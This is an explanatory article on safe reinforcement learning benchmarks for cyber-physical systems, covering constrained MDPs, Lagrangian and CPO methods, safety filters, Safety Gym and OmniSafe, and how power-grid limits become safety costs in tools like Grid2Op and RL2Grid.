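# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks for power grids, traffic and other cyber-physical systems

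## What a safe reinforcement learning benchmark consists of

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe RL adds limits that the controller must respect. A safe RL benchmark is a simulated system with a reward, a set of safety costs and a test protocol. Researchers use it to compare controllers on equal terms. The best-known early benchmarks used simulated robots. Other groups have since built benchmarks for cyber-physical systems, which are physical systems, such as power grids and road networks, that computers monitor and control.

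### A controller for a small grid

Suppose a street of twenty houses sits at the end of a power line. Some houses have solar panels, and a shared battery stands halfway along the street. Every fifteen minutes, a controller reads the voltage at each house and the charge left in the battery, then sets how much power the battery absorbs or releases. Its reward is the money the battery earns by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. The controller should also keep the voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, the band that *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses for voltage control. Strong sun around noon raises the voltage. If the price is also high at noon, a controller trained only to earn money will discharge the battery and raise the voltage further.

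The controller's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions, and is usually a neural network. In this example, an episode is one simulated day of 96 steps, and the return is the total reward over that day. Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The algorithm runs many simulated days and makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. Because the policy learns by trial and error, some of those days will include bad voltages, which is the main reason to train in a simulator.

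### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually write the limits down as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in 1999. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2019 that the field adopt it as its standard. With a single limit it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

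Here $\pi$ is the policy, $t$ counts the time steps up to the last one, $T$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The safety cost $c_t$ is a number that the environment returns, separately from the reward, when the controller breaks a limit. In the street example, it could be 1 for each quarter-hour in which some house is outside the voltage band and 0 otherwise. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over possible days, which differ in sun and demand. The cost limit $d$ is the largest average total cost at which the policy still counts as safe. For example, $d=2$ allows two bad quarter-hours a day on average. "Markov" means that the next state of the system depends only on the present state and action. If there are several limits, each has its own cost and its own $d$. Many papers also multiply the terms at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly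 below 1, so that later steps count for less.

A limit is preferable to a trade-off because people can usually say what outcome they would accept but rarely what a violation is worth in units of reward. Ray and colleagues add that safety tends to have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and $d$ marks that point. They also address the objection that the framework may only move the specification problem elsewhere, since somebody still has to design the cost function, and a badly designed one gives an unsafe controller that satisfies its constraint. They answer that people can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions, and that a list of "don'ts" probably transfers between tasks better than a list of "dos". That is a conjecture, and it does not help with a benchmark whose costs are already fixed.

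A policy with two bad quarter-hours every day has the same expected cost as one with 29 clean days followed by 60 bad quarter-hours on the thirtieth, so the average in the formula doesn't distinguish between them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter variant that requires the total cost to stay under the limit with a chosen probability. An instantaneous constraint is stricter still, because it must hold at every time step, while a cumulative constraint bounds only the total over an episode. According to Su and colleagues, most limits in a power system are instantaneous. The field's standard formalism therefore doesn't quite match the typical grid limit. Su and colleagues accept the cumulative form for planning, storage and load scheduling, and for some voltage and line limits that tolerate a short excess, but warn that it "may not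 fully capture all safety requirements".

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark implements this formula in software and has five parts. The first is the simulator, which computes the result of each action. For a grid, its core is a power flow calculation, which computes voltages and line flows from the power injected and consumed at each point. The policy learns from the simulator, so errors in the model carry over into the policy.

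The reward defines good performance. Su and colleagues give two common rewards for voltage control. The first penalises any distance from the nominal voltage, and the second penalises only the part that lies outside the permitted band. Moving a house's voltage from 1.03 to 1.00 per unit, both inside the band, increases only the first reward, so the two rewards train different controllers on the same grid.

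The safety costs define what counts as a violation and how much worse a large violation is than a small one. Gu and colleagues point out that loose costs may leave the controller unsafe, while a cost limit of zero can greatly reduce its reward.

Reference methods provide scores to compare new results against. They should include a learner trained on reward alone. If that learner is safe anyway, reward and safety don't conflict in the task, so the task can't be used to distinguish safe methods from ordinary ones.

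The test protocol specifies how long training lasts, how many seeds to run (a seed is a number that fixes the randomness of one training run) and which quantities to compare. Ray and colleagues recommend three: the final policy's return, its total cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. Of these, only the cost rate can distinguish two runs that end in equally good policies when one broke the limit ten times as often during training. This difference matters mainly if training will eventually happen on real equipment. Ray and colleagues also rank every policy that exceeds the cost limit below every policy that respects it, regardless of return. The environment often doesn't define this limit. In Safety Gym, the suite they released with the paper, the environment emits costs and the user chooses the limit $d$, so two groups can run the same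 environment but solve different problems.

### The methods that benchmarks compare

**Reward penalties.** The simplest approach subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and trains an ordinary RL algorithm on $r_t-\lambda c_t$. The result depends heavily on the weight $\lambda$. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the suite, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the best policy. If the weight is too large, the learner may stop exploring. Ray and colleagues stress that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right weight before training, so the designer has to find it by trial and error.

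**Lagrangian methods.** These let the algorithm do the guessing. They start from the Lagrangian, which joins the objective and the constraint in one expression. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ held fixed and updating $\lambda$ with step size $\alpha$. Suppose the street's limit is 2 bad quarter-hours a day, the current policy averages 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Then $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 × (10 − 2) = 0.4. If the average later drops to 1, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret a high final $\lambda$ as a sign that the policy gives up a lot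 of reward to stay within that limit. The method is easy to add to existing algorithms, and Su and colleagues call it the most commonly used one in power systems. Its weakness is that $\lambda$ responds to violations only after they happen. The cost therefore tends to swing above and below the limit during training, and the final policy is not guaranteed to stay within it.

**Constrained policy optimisation.** Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to be nearly safe, and not only the last. Their algorithm, CPO, estimates from the current policy's own data how a small change would alter both the return and the cost. It then picks the change that most improves the return among those whose predicted cost stays within $d$. Because the prediction holds only near the current policy, CPO also caps how far the new policy's action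 probabilities may move, at a distance $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy then satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $J_c$ is now the discounted cost and $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action shifts the expected future cost. Numbers show how loose this is. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 puts the bound 140 above the limit, although a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 after discounting. In practice CPO rests on approximations to the update, and the theorem offers little protection when they fail. Su and colleagues group it with projection methods, which they credit with strict constraint satisfaction at every step, yet they class the one voltage-control study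 in their survey that used CPO as a soft constraint. The second label fits the mathematics better. Work on the approach continues, for instance in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

**Safety filters.** A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a limit. On the street, the policy might set the battery to discharge at 50 kilowatts; the filter predicts a voltage of 1.06 at the last house and reduces the discharge to 30. Su and colleagues distinguish shields, whose rules engineers work out before training, from safety layers, which solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find an acceptable action. The original safety layer used a linear approximation of the system and assumed that at most one constraint is at risk of being broken at a time. Filters suit limits that must hold at every instant, and Su and colleagues report one distribution-grid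 controller with a guaranteed 100% safety rate. Such a guarantee depends on how accurate the filter's model of the grid is. Filters also make benchmark rankings harder to interpret, because a filter starts with knowledge of the physics that a Lagrangian learner has to acquire by making mistakes, and a ranking of the two partly reflects that difference.

### From Safety Gym to OmniSafe

Before 2019, papers tested safe RL methods on different environments with different procedures. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to give the field a common set of environments. A simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot is a point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged robot called Doggo. Hazardous areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects are in its way, and the layout changes at random in every episode, so memorising a route doesn't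 help. Eighteen environments have constraints, and nine easier ones have none. Each step with one or more unsafe contacts has a cost of 1.

Ray and colleagues compared two standard RL algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO, using three seeds per environment. They scaled the scores so that unconstrained PPO has a return of 1 and an excess cost, meaning cost above the limit, of 1. Across the eighteen environments, CPO had a return of 0.78 and an excess cost of 0.59. TRPO with a Lagrangian had a return of 0.33 and an excess cost of 0.02, and PPO with a Lagrangian had 0.24 and 0.03. CPO therefore has the highest return of the three constrained methods, but it comes last under the rule that an unsafe policy ranks below any safe one. This result contradicted the 2017 CPO paper, and Ray and colleagues attributed it to approximation errors on harder tasks. However,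 they tuned settings by hand and left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments had used to shape the costs. On the Doggo tasks, the two Lagrangian methods were nearly safe but had returns of only 0.05 and 0.00, because a robot that hardly moves hits very little.

Safety Gym relied on an interface to its physics engine that was no longer supported after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on current software and added two more robots for single-agent tasks, tasks that supply only camera images, and multi-agent tasks. They also added velocity tasks, in which a robot earns reward by running and incurs cost by running too fast. They released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, alongside the suite and ran the algorithms on 54 environments.

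The velocity tasks were fairly easy. PPO with a Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% and the reward by 45% compared with plain PPO, and the safe methods performed similarly. Their results differed more on navigation among random obstacles. In the published results for 20 navigation tasks, PPO with a Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on 14 and CPO on 8, which agrees in direction with the 2019 finding. During training, however, the Lagrangian method swung more widely between very safe and very unsafe episodes than CPO did. A variant that adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, the standard feedback rule of industrial control, spent less time in the very unsafe range.

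Ji and colleagues also ran CPO from three code bases. On a task where the car presses buttons, its cost was 1.75, 3.65 and 3.30 times the limit. An algorithm's score evidently depends on its implementation too, which is the practical argument for shared implementations. OpenAI had published code for its baselines, but Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, note that it had not been updated since its release and relied on an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. Their replacement, OmniSafe, is a software library with dozens of safe RL algorithms behind one interface, while Safety-Gymnasium provides the tasks for testing them. OmniSafe covers methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, methods that also learn a model of it, and offline methods that learn from recorded data. Its documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* supplies default settings, scripts for reproducing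 results, and training logs. Newer general suites include *CRAX* (2026), which emphasizes fast benchmarking.

The robot tasks mostly measure whether a learner can make progress through clutter while limiting the number of unsafe contacts, and whether that skill carries over to new layouts. Ji and colleagues caution that results from their simulated tasks may not transfer to complex real applications. Su and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the leading benchmark environment, but say that it does not address power system problems and recommend building grid environments using it as a template.

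### Why networks need their own benchmarks

Physics ties the limits of a network together. On a branching distribution grid, a standard linear approximation in the review by Su and colleagues gives the voltages as

$$V=\mathbf{R}p+\mathbf{X}q+V_0\mathbf{1}$$

where $V$ lists the squared voltage at every node, $p$ and $q$ list the active and reactive power fed in at each (reactive power does no net work but shifts the voltage), and $V_0$ is the squared voltage at the substation, added at every node. The matrices $\mathbf{R}$ and $\mathbf{X}$ depend on the wires, and all their entries are positive. A battery that releases power at one point therefore raises the voltage at every house on the street. When a robot swerves around a vase, the other vases stay where they are.

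A system can also have many limits. The street alone has twenty voltage bands, a maximum flow for each stretch of line and a capacity for the battery. Ray and colleagues combined all hazards into one cost with one limit, which is tolerable for a robot. On a grid, that sum can be the same whether one house is outside its voltage band for twenty steps or twenty houses are outside theirs for one, so users can't tell these cases apart unless the benchmark reports the costs separately. The original safety layer also assumed that only one constraint is at risk at a time, which fails on a grid because many houses can have high voltage at once on a sunny noon.

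Every robot action in Safety Gym is a continuous number between −1 and 1. Grid operators adjust power but also open and close switches, and a traffic signal shows one phase or another. Because a switch is either open or closed, a filter can't make a small correction to a switching decision, as it did when it cut the battery's order from 50 kilowatts to 30. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and 30 switches with two positions each have more than a billion joint settings.

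Actions on a network can cause harm later. Touching a vase incurs a cost at that step, but emptying a battery in the afternoon causes harm in the evening, when demand peaks and the battery has nothing left to release. To learn such links, a method has to weigh distant steps heavily, with $\gamma$ closer to 1, which loosens the CPO bound. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the bound's extra term about a hundred times larger.

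Finally, a network may have many controllers, each observing only its own neighbourhood. Safety-Gymnasium includes multi-agent tasks, but its multi-agent velocity tasks divide the joints of a single robot among several learners. *COGNAC*, a 2025 collection of cooperative tasks on graphs, is motivated by power grids, traffic lights and computer networks, where a single learner often struggles with the number of joint actions. In its experiments, learners trained independently with a version of PPO found the best joint policies and kept working as the networks grew. Standard methods that train controllers centrally but have them act separately were slower and less stable, which suggests that they need extra information or communication between controllers to capture the network's structure. A network benchmark therefore has to specify what each controller observes and whether controllers may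 communicate.

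## How physical limits become safety costs

A power line's thermal limit is the largest flow it can carry without overheating. To train a controller to respect that limit, a benchmark has to express it as a safety cost $c_t$. The calculation usually starts from the line's loading, which *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the flow through the line divided by its thermal limit. A line with a 100 MW limit has a loading of 1.1 when it carries 110 MW. The same 10 MW excess on a line with a 1,000 MW limit gives a loading of only 1.01.

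Some physical limits never become safety costs. In the grid-control contests that this survey covers, the environment, rather than the controller, manages voltage and balances generation with demand. Real operators also follow the N-1 standard, under which the grid must stay secure after any single component fails. A cost based only on present flows doesn't account for such failures, so it can be zero even when losing one line would bring down the grid.

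### Scoring a violation

Here $f_\ell$ is the flow on line $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is its thermal limit. The table gives four common costs for one time step. The last column applies them to a grid with two overloaded lines, both rated at 100 MW, one carrying 110 MW and the other 130 MW.

| Cost | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 if any $f_\ell>F_\ell$, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Count | number of lines with $f_\ell>F_\ell$ | 2 |
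| Excess | $\sum_\ell \max(0,\,f_\ell-F_\ell)$ | 40 |
| Squared excess | $\sum_\ell \max(0,\,f_\ell-F_\ell)^2$ | 1,000 |

The indicator cost is the easiest to interpret. It is 1 on any step that violates a limit, so its total over an episode is the number of such steps. However, it doesn't distinguish one overloaded line from ten. It also gives the learner no credit for partial progress, since a controller that reduces the flow on a line from 150 MW to 110 MW still has a cost of 1 if the line remains over its limit. Counting lines shows how many are overloaded, but still gives no credit for reducing an overload without ending it. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for transmission grids, counts the lines that are overloaded or that the simulator has disconnected to prevent damage.

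A cost based on the excess over a limit falls as a violation shrinks, even before the violation ends. Su and colleagues cite a voltage-control study that uses this kind of cost, $\sum_i \max(|v_i-1|-0.05,\,0)$, where $v_i$ is the voltage at point $i$ relative to nominal. On the street of twenty houses, one house at 1.06 gives a cost of 0.01, and so do ten houses at 1.051. If the excess is squared, 50 MW over the limit counts 2,500 times as much as 1 MW over, so a learner may almost ignore small overloads.

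One reason for a cost to account for the size of an overload is that the heat resistance produces in a line grows with the square of the current. At a fixed voltage, a line at 150% of its limit produces 2.25 times as much heat as at the limit, while a line at 101% produces only 1.02 times as much. Duration matters too, since a line can cool between short overloads, but none of the four costs distinguishes six overloaded steps in a row from six isolated ones. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) therefore bases a separate safety measure on the longest unbroken run of violating steps, divided by the length of the episode.

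### Three controllers on one line

Suppose a line has a limit of 100 MW and an episode lasts ten steps. Controller A runs the line at 101 MW for six steps and within the limit for the other four. Controller B runs it at 150 MW for one step and within the limit for the rest. Controller C runs it at 102 MW in step two and causes the grid to collapse in step three, ending the episode after two completed steps.

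| Measure | A | B | C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded steps | 6 | 1 | 1 | B and C, A |
| Summed excess (MW) | 6 | 50 | 2 | C, A, B |
| Summed squared excess | 6 | 2,500 | 4 | C, A, B |
| Maximum excess (MW) | 1 | 50 | 2 | A, C, B |
| Overloaded steps per step survived | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | B, C, A |
| Summed excess per step survived (MW) | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | A, C, B |

Each controller ranks first or ties for first on at least two measures. C does not rank last on any measure, although it is the only controller that blacked out the grid. C did little damage to the line before the collapse and could do none afterwards. Dividing by the number of steps it survived removes only part of this advantage.

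A benchmark can correct for this by adding a penalty for each step lost to the collapse. If each of the eight lost steps counts as one violation, C's count rises from 1 to 9 and C comes last. On summed excess, the penalty would have to exceed 6 MW per lost step for C to rank below B. The right penalty depends on how bad a blackout is compared with an overload, which someone has to decide because it can't be calculated from line loading.

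The example also assumes that the line stays in service. RL2Grid's simulator disconnects a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps, so under controller A the line would disconnect early and its flow would move to other lines. The same policy can therefore have different costs in two simulators that use the same cost formula.

### One cost or several

Violations of different grid limits are measured in different units. If a designer adds megawatts of line overload to voltage deviations expressed as fractions of nominal voltage, a 1 MW overload on one line counts as much as a 100% voltage deviation at one house. A serious deviation of 2% then barely changes the total. Rescaling the terms helps, but any choice of scale determines how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others.

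Separate costs avoid the exchange rate, because each has its own limit and a Lagrangian method can learn a separate weight for each. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of five power-system tasks, takes this approach. In its transmission task, a controller switches and adjusts 54 generators. One cost records overloaded lines and another records shortfalls in reserve, the spare capacity that covers surprises. A learner trained on operating cost alone violated the lines' thermal limits in 36% of all evaluations and reserve margins in 7%. A Lagrangian version with one adaptive penalty for each type of violation reduced these rates to 6% and 0%, a difference between the two types that a single summed cost would have concealed.

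### Setting the limit

A cost needs a limit to define which policies are safe. The limit can apply to each step (an instantaneous constraint) or to the episode's total (a cumulative constraint). Su and colleagues also describe a limit on the average cost per step. Limits on the total and the average are equivalent if every episode has the same length, but not if some end early. With ten-step episodes, an allowance of five overloaded steps corresponds to an average of 0.5. Controller C uses a fifth of the allowance if the limit is on the total, and all of it if the limit is on the average.

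When the cost limit is positive, the form of the cost changes which controllers are safe. With a cost limit of 5, B and C pass if the cost counts overloaded steps, only C passes if it sums the excess, and A and C pass if it takes the maximum excess. With a cost limit of zero, all three fail on every measure. At that limit, any cost that is positive when a physical limit is broken and zero otherwise defines the same set of safe policies, so the choice between a count and an excess affects only how easily a learner finds a safe policy.

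In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that cost limits above zero are the wrong target when a violation would be catastrophic. If each violation has a cost of 1, Safety-Gymnasium's usual limit of 25 allows violations in 2.5% of an episode's 1,000 steps, a rate no one would accept for collisions with people. They also object that researchers end up tuning the limit like any other training setting. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 for existing methods, safety on the easier tasks got significantly worse with no substantial gain in reward. On harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly got worse.

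A limit of zero is hard to train for, though. The Lagrangian weight rises by a multiple of $J_c(\pi)-d$, which can't be negative when $d=0$ and costs are never negative. The weight therefore never falls, and an early run of violations can leave the learner permanently overcautious. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) notes that when the limit on an episode's total cost is near zero, the learner either fails to improve or still incurs cost. Wagner and colleagues found the same dilemma on a hard navigation task. With a limit of zero, CPO completed 86% of episodes without a violation but had a negative return. Their own method had a positive return, and 68% of its episodes had no violations.

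A positive limit makes more sense than a limit of zero for harm that accumulates, such as wear. RL2Grid sets a limit of zero for unmet demand and for parts of the grid that become isolated, and a positive limit for line overloads.

### Design choices that change what a cost means

**Ending the episode at a violation.** If the episode ends at the first violation and that violation costs 1, the total is either 0 or 1, and its average over many episodes is the probability of failure. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this as a standard way to express a failure probability in a CMDP. It no longer works when the violation that ends the episode differs from the ones that the cost records, as it did for controller C. Early termination can also make costs misleadingly low. For example, if a one-legged robot has to hop without exceeding a speed limit, it can stay under the limit by falling over at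 once. In Wagner and colleagues' results for the hopping task, neither a method called C-TRPO nor their own method had violations in any episode, but C-TRPO had a return of only 4.2, compared with 860 for theirs.

A reward that is always negative can also favour a blackout. If running the grid costs £100 per step and the reward is the negative of that cost, controller C's return is −£200 and A's is −£1,000, so the blackout is the cheapest outcome. RL2Grid counteracts this by giving a positive reward for every step that the grid survives.

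Ji and colleagues note that a family of methods in OmniSafe ends an episode during training when the cost exceeds its set range, and that some of these methods' reported costs are therefore exactly 25.00, the limit in those experiments. These costs result from the stopping rule and are little evidence of how the policy would behave if the episode continued.

Suppose the environment repairs unsafe actions before applying them, so that it in effect contains a safety filter. If controller B requests a flow of 150 MW and the environment reduces it to 100 MW, the cost is now zero, and B looks as safe as a controller that requested 100 MW.

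*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that if each correction lowers the reward, the policy can learn to avoid unsafe proposals, and a well-trained policy no longer needs the safeguard. If the reward stays the same, the policy never learns which proposals were unsafe and will need the safeguard in operation too. Similarly, when a benchmark repairs actions silently, its costs measure the policy and the repair together and don't transfer to a system without the repair. Reporting the size of each correction, 50 MW in this case, as an extra cost would separate the policy's performance from the effect of the repair.

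**Putting the violation in both reward and cost.** Many grid rewards already include a penalty for overloads. Let $v_t$ be the violation at step $t$, and suppose the reward is $r_t-w\,v_t$ while the safety cost is $v_t$ as well. A Lagrangian method then trains on

$$r_t-w\,v_t-\lambda\,v_t \;=\; r_t-(w+\lambda)\,v_t .$$

When the reward already penalizes violations with weight $w$, the total penalty is $w+\lambda$, but the algorithm adjusts only $\lambda$. If a total penalty of 5 is enough to meet the limit and $w$ is 2, $\lambda$ settles at about 3 and understates the penalty needed. If 1.5 is enough, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the policy remains more cautious than the limit requires. The overlap also distorts comparisons with a baseline trained on reward alone. That baseline is already penalized for violations, and a safer policy gets a higher return partly because it is safer, so the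 conflict between reward and safety looks smaller than it is. RL2Grid partly has this overlap. Its reward includes the margin between each line's flow and its capacity, which turns negative in an overload, and its overload constraint counts the same event. Its fixed reward penalty for disconnected lines, however, applies only in the versions without constraints.

### What a limit on the expected total leaves open

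A limit on the expected total cost averages over the steps of an episode and over episodes. The first average lets a controller use its whole allowance in one step. For example, a total allowance of 60 MW of excess over ten steps permits controller B's single step at 150 MW, although the designer may have intended 6 MW in every step. The second average hides bad episodes among good ones, as in the month with one very bad day. A limit on the expected excess at each step removes the averaging over time but not over episodes, so a 5 MW limit would still permit controller B's 50 MW overload on one day in ten.

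Discounting also distorts the safety cost. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 15-minute steps starting at midnight, a violation at 8 p.m., during the evening peak in demand, counts only 0.45 times as much as one at the start of the day.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, compared policies' average costs with the costs of their worst episodes. They trained policies with five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25, and ran 100 test episodes for each policy. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so their bad episodes were unsurprising. The clearest example of a safe average hiding bad episodes is CPO on the goal-reaching task, where the mean cost was 19, within the limit, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged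 139.

Marchesini and colleagues state that unmet demand and isolated parts of the grid are instantaneous constraints in real operations, but that they model them as cumulative constraints to suit popular safe RL methods. They set the limit for both to zero, which removes most of the difference, because a non-negative cost can have an expected total of zero only if there are no violations. The difference remains for their overload constraint, which has a positive limit and so permits some overload.

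### Stricter constraints and what they require

**Probability constraints.** One alternative is to limit the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\Pr\big(c_t>0\ \text{for some}\ t\big)\le\delta .$$

This constraint requires the environment to report every violation, however small, but not its size. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to enforce it with an ordinary cumulative cost. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number to $\delta$ also limits the probability to $\delta$. This limit can be far too strict. If violations always come in runs of six steps, like controller A's, and the designer accepts one bad day in a hundred, an expected count of 0.01 permits only one such day in six hundred. *Towards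 Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a suitable cumulative cost can imply a probability constraint, but the two are not equivalent.

A looser substitute limits the average probability of being unsafe over all steps. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that this condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a controller that runs in 15-minute steps and is unsafe in exactly one step every day is safe in 95 of 96 steps, about 99% of the time, but never gets through a full day safely.

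Checking that a failure probability is small also takes many test episodes. If a policy has no violations in 100 test episodes, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a policy with that rate would pass the test roughly one time in twenty.

**Almost-sure constraints** require the limit to hold with probability one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out several versions, including limits on the total cost of each episode and on the cost at each step, and requires them to hold even during training. For a per-step limit, an indicator can only show that a violation has happened. A safety filter needs an estimate of how close a proposed action would come to the limit before the action is taken, so the benchmark has to supply the flow or voltage itself and a way to predict it.

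The cost must also exclude violations that no controller could prevent. If a storm disconnects a line and the environment counts the disconnection as a cost, no policy can satisfy the constraint. RL2Grid's overload cost excludes disconnections caused by scheduled maintenance or by a simulated opponent that attacks lines. It still counts the overloads that result from these disconnections, and some of those overloads may also be unavoidable.

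**State augmentation.** A policy that observes only the present flow can't know whether it is about to commit its first violation or its sixth. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the missing information to the state. In the version that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the policy observes the unspent fraction of its allowance:

$$z_0=1,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{d}.$$

If controller A is allowed five overloaded steps, its balance is zero after the fifth and −0.2 after the sixth. Once the balance is negative, a penalty replaces the reward. Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping the total cost within the limit is equivalent to never letting the cost of a step exceed what is left of the allowance. This turns a cumulative constraint into an instantaneous one, and any ordinary RL algorithm can train on the modified task.

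The method needs an environment that reports the cost immediately, because a total at the end of the episode comes too late to guide any action. The cost also can't be negative. If a line with spare capacity produced a negative cost, a controller could increase its remaining allowance in quiet hours and use it for a large overload later. The limit $d$ has to be known and positive, because the formula divides by it.

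Sootla and colleagues report that their algorithms can outperform leading alternatives when satisfying the constraint is especially important. But when Tetteh and Fleming tried four combinations of allowance and penalty on the goal-reaching task, none brought the worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit. As the penalties grew stronger, the return approached zero while the average cost of those episodes stayed above about 130. Three other kinds of strict constraint failed in the same way. On two tasks with speed limits, several methods brought the worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit and kept a useful return, including Lagrangian methods trained with a lower cost limit. Their explanation is that safe episodes on the speed tasks are frequent and still earn a high return, while on the navigation tasks they are either rare or earn little.

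## Benchmarks for operating transmission grids

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from power stations to cities. Its operators watch the flow on every line and intervene when a line nears its thermal limit. The main RL benchmarks for this job run on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that started at RTE, the French transmission operator. LF Energy, an umbrella organisation for open-source energy software, now hosts the project.

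### One five-minute step

Grid2Op plays back prepared time series of demand and generation. The two balance at every step, but the series do not account for which lines connect power stations to customers or how much power those lines can carry. The controller has to keep the resulting power flows within the limits of the actual lines, and it normally receives only the current values of demand and generation, not future ones.

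According to Grid2Op's documentation, the simulator starts each step by checking the controller's action against the rules, and it replaces an illegal action with no action. By default, Grid2Op's *Parameters* allow a change at one substation and on one line per step. The simulator then loads the next values of demand and generation and works out what each generator should produce. If the generators can't reach those outputs, the episode ends. For example, it ends if a controller cuts solar output by 110 MW and the other generators can add only 100 MW in five minutes. An optional setting trims the cut to 100 MW instead. This is action repair, which the documentation calls a bit of a cheat because the environment trims the action using exact information about what will happen next.

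Lines can also go out of service during the step. The observation includes planned maintenance in advance, but faults such as storm damage come without warning. Some Grid2Op environments add an opponent that can disconnect a line at any step.

A power flow calculation then gives the flow on every line, and the episode ends if the calculation has no solution. Otherwise, the simulator imitates a real grid's protective equipment. It disconnects a line immediately if the flow exceeds a set multiple of the thermal limit, or after two steps if the flow stays above the limit. The disconnected line's power moves to other lines, so the simulator recalculates the flows and checks again until no more lines disconnect or no solution exists. A line disconnected this way stays out for ten steps, or 50 minutes.

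Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW to a city, 80 MW on each. Maintenance takes one line out, and the other two carry 120 MW each. The controller has about ten minutes to respond. If it does nothing, the simulator disconnects both lines, the city loses its supply and the episode ends. If one of the two lines drops out first, the other must carry all 240 MW. With the immediate cut-off set at twice the limit, or 200 MW, the simulator disconnects that line within the same step.

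The usual score is the survival rate, the share of an episode's planned steps completed before the grid collapses. Because episode lengths differ, a survival rate of 1 means a month of operation in RL2Grid but less than 17 hours in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), which caps episodes at 200 steps.

### Redispatching and switching

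One way to relieve the overloaded lines is redispatching, or changing how much each generator produces. If power stations outside the city produce 40 MW less and those inside produce 40 MW more, the two remaining lines carry 100 MW each, exactly their limit. A controller can also curtail wind and solar power or use batteries. These actions are continuous, so a learner can make small corrections. However, they interfere with other companies' production, which costs money, and generators can only change their output at a limited rate.

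The alternative is to change the grid's topology, the pattern of connections between its parts. Inside a substation, every line, generator and load connects to one of two metal bars, called busbars. Normally they all share one busbar, so the substation works as a single junction. Moving some of them to the second busbar splits the substation into two junctions, which reroutes power across the grid. Operators only have to flip switches, so the change costs very little.

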